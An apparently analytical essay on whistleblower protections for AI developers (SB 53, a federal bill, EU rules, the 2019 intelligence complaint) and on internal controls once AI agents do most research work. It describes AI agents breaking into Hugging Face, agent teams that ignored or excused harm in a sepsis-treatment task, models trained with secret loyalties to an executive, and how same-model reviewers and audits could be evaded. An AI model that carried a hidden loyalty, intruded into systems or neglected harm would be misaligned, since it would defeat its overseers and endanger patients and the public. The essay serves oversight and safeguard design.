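California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, contains the state's first whistleblower protections written for AI developers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report a developer for breaking the law, including for violations of the Act itself, such as making materially misleading statements about its safety framework or failing to report a serious incident.

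A narrower group, called "covered employees", is protected when reporting dangers that break no law. These are people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks the term probably includes most staff whose work relates to safety, but a court may have to decide. If the engineer who found the disabled monitor builds training software, it is uncertain whether the protection applies.

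The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to help make a weapon of mass destruction, escape its developer's control, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. LawAI objects that almost nobody can estimate a novel risk this precisely, and points out that New York protects people who warn of significant harm to a single person.

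The last condition leaves a gap that matters especially for a sole developer. If an executive planned to use the company's models to attack a rival's computers or help a faction seize power, the danger would generally fall outside this definition because people would be directing the model. Employees could still report a crime they reasonably believed had occurred, but they would have less protection for warning of one that had not happened yet.

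Large developers must also provide a channel through which covered employees can report anonymously, and must update the employee monthly and the board quarterly. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" what they reported to win a retaliation claim. Someone who reports an honest hunch may therefore have no case if their name leaks and the company retaliates.

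Employees who qualify can sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation, and the company has to prove it had another reason for its actions. The state's own penalty is at most $10,000, which is trivial for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It is also unclear what happens after a report arrives. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken a law, and LawAI found no federal authority with established responsibility for these risks.

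SB 53 does not protect contractors, although AI companies often use them to test their models. An analysis by a California Assembly committee lists their removal among the changes to the bill. The Act forbids contracts that stop covered employees from reporting, but Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) lists only officials and certain colleagues as protected recipients. So a promise never to criticise the company in public, like OpenAI's former non-disparagement clause, would not obviously break that rule.

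### Congress and the European Union

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections that would also cover contractors. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. Both versions were still proposals in August 2026.

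The difference would have mattered that summer. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face and warned a government agency, it is unclear whether any law would have protected them. Judges would not have to invent a meaning for the "substantial and specific" test, because federal law already uses it for government employees.

The European Union opened an anonymous reporting channel for breaches of its AI Act in November 2025, and since August 2026 its general whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches. The directive covers contractors and former staff and, LawAI notes, family members. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But it protects only reports of breaches of EU law, so it offers less than Grassley's bill to someone who has found a danger that no rule forbids. It would also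 probably do little for an engineer employed in San Francisco.

| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Not protected | Protected in the defence bill version | Protected |
| Danger that breaks no law | Catastrophic risks, reported by covered employees | Substantial and specific dangers | Generally not protected |
| Telling the public | Not protected | Aimed at internal and government reports | Protected in limited cases |
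| Status at the latest report | In force | Not passed | In force |

### Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and the press soon began calling him a whistleblower. His case differs from most in that he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that competition would lead it to cut corners (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). He had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

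Coxon was therefore giving an expert's opinion on social media about where the industry was heading. SB 53 would have protected very little of this, because he told the public and the main danger he described was in the future. He relied instead on public attention. According to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It also called for a lawful and verifiable way for companies to jointly pace the release of powerful models. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also stressed that current models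 pose little risk.

Coxon repeated the warning on 5 October to all 51 members of the New York City Council. He testified that the companies work like start-ups that "move fast, break things, fix them later", and that human extinction was a possible result (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). According to Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, he added that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. An auditor could check the claim about code, so it is more useful to a regulator than a forecast of extinction.

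Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified under subpoena. Turner said he had sent Google DeepMind's chief executive 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures for a Pentagon deal. Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing the proposals. Logan Graham, testifying for Anthropic, welcomed "smart regulation", accepted that getting AI wrong would have real consequences, and did not dispute that states and cities had a role.

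Little that followed Coxon's resignation was binding. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown within days, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. At the end of September, AI executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, who had earlier called the warnings a "hoax". Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nobody can say how much of this was due to Coxon, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months before.

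The New York City Council was considering ten bills, including one that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines paid by AI companies. Its speaker, Julie Menin, also invited current and former employees to come forward, on the record or in confidence (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*).

### With nowhere else to go

Suppose a researcher earns $1 million a year and could find an equally good job at a rival within three months. Being fired would cost them about $250,000. If there were only one AGI developer, their next best job might pay $300,000, and they would lose $3.5 million over five years. A reward of 30% of the largest fine under SB 53 would be $300,000, which is enough to cover the loss if rivals exist but less than a tenth of the loss if there is only one developer.

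Former employees would have less to fear, because the industry would have no other employer for them to offend. But their knowledge would soon be out of date, and the developer could still hold their shares.

Staff might have more power as a group, because a sole developer could not easily replace hundreds of specialists. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit unless he returned, and he was back within days. But the threat was believable because Microsoft had offered all of them jobs. A sole developer's staff could strike, but they could not take the work elsewhere.

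A whistleblower's claims would also be harder to check. Coxon's colleagues could confirm parts of what he said, and Hugging Face knew independently that someone had broken into its systems. If an employee reported that a sole developer's newest model was hiding its abilities, few outsiders would know enough to judge, and most people with access to the model would work for the developer. A mistaken warning would be just as hard to disprove.

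A court might be more willing to reinstate a researcher dismissed by the only AGI developer than the inspectors general whom Trump fired illegally. The judge in their case declined to reinstate them, partly because their losses seemed repairable. The researcher could argue more convincingly that money cannot replace a job that exists nowhere else.

The government would probably classify much of the work, which would close off the press to whistleblowers. In 2018, Reality Winner, a contractor at the National Security Agency, was sentenced to more than five years in prison for sending one classified report to a news site. The law she was convicted under has no public-interest defence.

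The remaining recipients of a whistleblower's report might themselves rely on the project. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it would offer little protection to staff on a government-run project. Federal employees can usually take retaliation complaints to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency, but Trump dismissed its head in February 2025. A government that relied on a private developer's models for defence might also not want to hear that they were unsafe.

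Hastings-Woodhouse identifies further gaps in federal law. The Office of Special Counsel has called it "untested" whether the law protects people who use an internal dissent channel, such as the nuclear regulator's. Contractors can report a "substantial and specific danger", but such a danger may be hard to prove because experts disagree so much about AI. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests naming dissent channels in the statutes and protecting anyone who reasonably believes that their disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

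The contractor law also excludes the intelligence agencies, so if the government placed its AGI project inside the National Security Agency, contractors would have to rely on the weaker rules for intelligence staff. The choice of agency could therefore matter as much as the wording of a new whistleblower clause.

### The route for secret information

Intelligence officers already work for something close to a single employer, since few other jobs use their skills and clearances. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave them a legal way to report to Congress.

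An employee or contractor takes an "urgent concern" to the agency's inspector general. An urgent concern is a serious abuse, violation of law or problem in an intelligence activity involving classified information, but not a difference of opinion about policy. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the agency's head, who must pass it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes on an inaccurate version, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must first tell the agency's head and follow instructions on how to contact the committees securely.

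The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 did not ban retaliation. Later rules did, first for employees and in 2018 for contractors, but the statutory ban leaves enforcement to the President. An employee who loses an appeal inside the agency can ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case, but the panel can only recommend a remedy to the agency's head. Courts also seldom question the withdrawal of a security clearance, which intelligence officers need to do their jobs.

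### The complaint of August 2019

The best-known test of this route began on 25 July 2019, when President Trump asked Ukraine's president by phone to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. A CIA officer heard about the call from colleagues and passed on concerns anonymously, through another person, to the agency's top lawyer. The lawyer consulted the White House and the Justice Department, so people close to the President knew about the allegation before the officer had filed a formal complaint.

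On 12 August the officer sent a complaint to Michael Atkinson, the intelligence agencies' inspector general. Atkinson noted signs that the officer might favour a rival candidate, but found the complaint credible and urgent. On 26 August, 14 days after receiving it, he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence.

Maguire had seven days to forward the complaint to Congress. He asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which Katyal thought could not be both adviser and judge. The office concluded that the complaint was not an urgent concern, because the President is not a member of the intelligence community and the call was not an intelligence activity under Maguire's authority. Maguire withheld the complaint. About 70 inspectors general later signed a letter objecting to this reading, which they feared would discourage other whistleblowers.

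The Act gave Atkinson no way to overrule Maguire. On 9 September, Atkinson told the intelligence committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. The House committee's chairman issued a subpoena, and newspapers began to report the complaint's substance. On 25 September, the day after the House opened an impeachment inquiry, the White House released a record of the call and Congress received the complaint. The complaint had taken 44 days to reach Congress, about twice the legal maximum.

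Trump compared the officer's sources to spies. The officer stayed officially anonymous, but some of Trump's supporters circulated a name. The House impeached Trump in December and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. On 3 April Trump gave Congress the required 30 days' notice that he was removing Atkinson, but the administration put Atkinson on leave immediately, so he could not work during the notice period.

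The complaint reached Congress, which is evidence that a secret warning about the most powerful person in the government can get there. But it did so because Atkinson was willing to write to Congress, the opposition controlled the House, and journalists learned of the dispute. If the President's party had controlled both chambers, the committees might well have dropped the matter. A law for an AGI project should state that an urgent concern includes the conduct of whoever runs the project, and should stop its director from withholding a complaint, as Maguire did.

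### Warning without leaking

Companies and governments have good reasons to fear disclosure. A public post explaining how a model escaped its test environment could help others repeat the escape, and details about a new training method could help a rival state. A spy could also pretend to be a whistleblower, and some honest whistleblowers will be wrong. OpenAI's defence of its October dismissals rested on the handling of sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), which shows how easily disputes about whistleblowing and about protecting secrets can become mixed.

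The usual answer is to give recipients security clearances, as the 1998 Act does. For an AGI project, recipients would also need technical staff, because a congressional committee could not tell from a transcript whether a model was deceiving its testers. California takes a small step in the same direction by exempting employees' reports from its public records law, so reporting to the attorney general does not make the information public.

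If the recipient of a report had a right of inspection, the employee would not have to copy any secrets. An engineer who noticed a disabled monitor, for example, could report the time, the name of the system and where the log is kept, and the recipient could then fetch the log. This reduces the risk of a leak and gives the employer less excuse to fire the engineer for taking documents. It works only if the developer cannot alter the log first, which is a reason to keep a copy outside its systems.

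In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, a surrogate argues an objector's case, and the surrogate could also hide the name of an engineer who objects. Anonymity protects someone in a department of 300 better than someone in a group of six who can see the monitoring settings. For small groups, the law would have to assume that managers will guess who objected. It could forbid them to dismiss or reassign anyone in the group, or withdraw anyone's clearance, until an outside body had reviewed the reasons.

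Third Opinion helps AI company employees at an earlier stage, when they are unsure whether a practice is dangerous. They can put questions to independent experts without revealing confidential details. Some worries would turn out to be unfounded, which would spare both the employee and the company a formal complaint. A sole developer's staff would have more trouble finding experts who knew enough to answer, so the government might have to pay for a small group of cleared specialists who had left the project and no longer held shares in it.

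## Internal checks when AI systems do most of the work

Whistleblowing depends on people who see that something is wrong and care enough to act, and so did the checks at NASA, in the nuclear agencies and in the intelligence services. Roger Boisjoly argued against launching Challenger. Thiokol's managers overruled him and their other engineers, but they did it in front of people who later testified. Michael Atkinson told Congress about a complaint that his superior was withholding. An AGI developer could eventually do most of its work without anyone who might notice a problem, refuse to take part or report it.

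### How much AI agents already do

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent running, and the count includes agents that other agents start. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures running time, so it does not mean that agents did three times as much useful work as people. The ratio was below one before June, so it more than tripled in under three months.

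People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. In the six months before the announcement, agents also needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours.

Anthropic's model Claude now writes about 90% of the company's code, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic says Claude also leads about a quarter of the work of building its next models (KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become the bottleneck by June. That pressure gives reviewers a reason to skim, which fits Jacob Coxon's testimony that staff no longer check the code very carefully.

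Automation also means colleagues talk to each other less. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen this year because agents now solve many of these problems, and one team has stopped holding office hours. This saves time, but office hours also give engineers a chance to hear about experiments that nobody approved. OpenAI has not measured whether its staff now know less about one another's work.

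### Staff who would not refuse

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. A leader who replaced them with AI systems trained to obey one person would escape that limit. The paper calls such systems "singularly loyal".

A developer can weaken its internal checks without anyone plotting to do so. In one scenario, a developer builds an AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers persuade the company that these would slow the work. The AI will then carry out instructions that are legal but wrong, including ones that help somebody seize power later.

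An AI that is secretly loyal to the chief executive is harder to deal with than one that is openly loyal. In 2025, building one would have taken a lot of technical work by people who might have told others. If AI systems did the development, a chief executive could order them to put the loyalty into the next model, which could pass it on to its successors. The loyalty could eventually reach government and military systems without anyone else knowing.

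Forethought expects methods for detecting secret loyalties to improve along with methods for creating them, so it does not assume that a secret loyalty is harder to find than to create. It worries that auditors may have weaker AI than the developer, or too little access. A sole project makes both problems worse. Its own audits would also be unreliable, partly because the AI auditors might share the loyalty they were looking for.

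If there were two developers, each could use its own AI to examine the other's. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson says that two companies with separate training methods would provide much of the protection, because a secret loyalty in one company's model gives little reason to expect one in the other's. Davidson also thinks a very carefully designed single project could be safer than today's arrangements, because so little now constrains the heads of AI companies. Even so, Davidson thinks regulating several projects would probably be safer still. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called that number "very made up".

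### Keeping people in charge of each stage

Forethought recommends separation of duties, which means splitting a task so that no single person can complete or conceal it. Different teams of people should control different stages of AI development, even after AI systems could run all of them. Several people should review all the code that goes into making a model.

Access rules should bind the most senior executives, who could otherwise demand a model without safeguards by arguing that it would make them more productive. The developer could make such a model available only through a system that records every use, or only when several people agree. It could also choose not to train one.

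The developer should take a digital fingerprint of each model as soon as training ends, which is a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. Staff would keep copies of the fingerprint in several safe places and regularly check the model in use against them. The developer should also log internal use and have reviewers look at each user's requests over time in light of that person's job, because a single request may look innocent.

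*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an Internal Deployment Team and an Overseeing Board at each company could run some of these controls. They would supervise decisions about internal use and monitor whether staff follow the rules. Access would be tiered by what each person needs.

Outside auditors would need to see the training data. Forethought cites an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who trained a hidden objective into a model and asked teams to find it. Teams that could read the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. The experiment tested only one planted objective, but it suggests that an auditor without the data could easily pass a compromised model.

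Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also suggest that AI systems could alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. This would partly replace the employees who might once have reported it. But the alerts would be least reliable if the AI were loyal to the people planning the coup.

### One insider and three teams

Suppose the head of research at a sole developer wants the next model to take their side in any dispute over who runs the company. If one department handles everything, the head of research can have the same AI staff make the change and test the result without any other person knowing.

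Suppose the developer splits the work among three teams. The data team chooses what the model learns from, and a person outside that team approves each batch. The code team owns the training program, which accepts only approved batches. The test team takes no instructions from the other two and receives the finished model with a list of every batch and every code change.

If the head of research controls only the data team, they can prepare the material but cannot sign it. If they control only the code team, they could try to remove the signature rule, but other reviewers would have to approve the change, and it would also appear on the testers' list. If they control only the test team, they could pass a bad model but could not make one. If they altered the model after the tests, its fingerprint would no longer match and the deployment staff would refuse it.

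The head of research would therefore need help from other teams, and anyone they approached could tell the board. A chief executive who appoints the head of every team could still bypass the split, so the board should choose at least the testers and the person who signs.

Reviewers also need time to understand what they approve. If AI systems prepare 400 batches a day, one person working eight hours has 72 seconds for each. That person could sign every batch but check very little, so the developer should limit the number of batches to what its reviewers can read.

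### What a determined leader could remove

In their Forethought paper, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that a powerful leader might well remove many of these safeguards while seizing power. They still think the safeguards would substantially reduce the risk, for three reasons. A leader cannot remove some of them alone. For example, a government that buys AI under contract cannot rewrite the terms without the seller's agreement. Removing others would deprive other powerful people of information or influence, so they might resist. A leader also has less excuse to drop a safeguard that hardly slows the work.

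They also argue that many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy chance, so safeguards that a determined person could defeat might still prevent most attempts. This is probably their best argument, because it fits how checks have failed elsewhere. JPMorgan's traders wanted a more convenient risk model, and Thiokol's managers wanted to satisfy a customer. Neither group set out to destroy a safety system, and both might have stopped if getting around it had been a little harder.

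The argument about contracts is weaker for a sole developer. If the government ran the project, the same President could control both the buyer and the seller. Forethought suggests requiring the legislature to approve appointments and removals at the top of a centralised project. In the United States the Senate can confirm appointments, but after *Slaughter* a rule requiring its approval for removals would very probably be unconstitutional.

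A leader with AI staff could also act much faster. In January 2025 the White House needed agency employees to cut off the dismissed inspectors' access, and any of those employees could have objected or told a journalist. With AI administrators, one instruction might be enough. A developer could require 30 days' notice to its board before anyone changed the access rules. The computer systems would have to enforce the delay, because a legal duty to give Congress 30 days' notice did not stop the White House from dismissing the inspectors at once. No manager should be able to switch the delay off alone.

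### When every agent leaves safety to another

AI staff can fail at safety even if nobody has corrupted them. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. One task was to write a program that decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

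The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even with no unnecessary treatment, that would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

With Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that behaves well alone, or in one kind of team, will behave well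 in a different kind of team.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program. When they saw harm, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to another agent. In the sepsis task, single agents led teams by 24 points across the five models. Controlling for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it cut that lead to four points. In the news task, these behaviours consistently explained the gap for only one model.

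The researchers then tried different ways of organising the teams. These are the results for sepsis, again across all five models:

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13, which could be chance |
| Written safety specification | 15 |
| Named safety lead | 26 |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, but it was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. OpenAI's rule that three teams share the duty to pause a suspicious activity could have the same weakness as the ordinary teams. This is another reason to name one person on each shift who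 holds that duty.

These results come from one company's models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the agents' behaviour from their transcripts. The agents also shared a goal and had no leader who wanted the harm to continue. The study is therefore good evidence that a named owner makes a team more likely to notice and fix problems, but it provides little evidence about whether the owner would stand up to a chief executive.

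### Whether copies of one model are separate checkers

A sole developer would be tempted to use its best model as researcher, safety reviewer and auditor. One fault in the model could then affect all three roles, even if the organisation chart showed them as separate offices.

Suppose a model misses 10% of serious flaws. Five reviewers with that miss rate would all miss the same flaw only once in 100,000 cases if their errors were independent. But if the model cannot recognise 8% of serious flaws, five copies of it will all miss those, so using five copies instead of one would cut the share of missed flaws only from 10% to about 8%.

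A copy of the same model can still be a useful check. The safety lead in the sepsis task ran on the same model as the programmers but found problems they had missed, because its job was to look for them. Anthropic has Claude check proposed changes to its code, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This is encouraging, but human engineers wrote that code, so it is weak evidence of how well Claude finds its own mistakes.

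A copy of a model is least useful as a reviewer when the model has a secret loyalty, since the copy would have it too. METR faced a milder version of this problem when it used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the Hugging Face transcripts, some of which came from other copies of Sol.

Two AI reviewers should count as separate only if different people trained them, on different data, and different people give them instructions. A developer can also measure how separate they are, for example by planting 200 flaws in a body of code and asking both reviewers to find them. If one misses 20 and the other misses 30, they would both miss about three of the same flaws if their errors were independent. If they both miss the same 15, the second reviewer adds much less than an independent one would.

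A sole developer has a few ways to get a separate reviewer. It could keep an older model whose fingerprint outsiders have held for years, though it would be weaker and miss more problems. It could pay a second team to train a reviewer from scratch, which would be expensive and take chips that the researchers wanted. People could also read a random sample of what the AI reviewers had passed. Comparing fingerprints needs no AI judgement, so it would still work if every model were compromised, as long as someone outside management held the original fingerprints and ran the comparison.

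The second team would be an obvious target for budget cuts, because it would build a weaker model that the developer could not sell. The board would have to control the team's money and chips, and decide when to retire its model.
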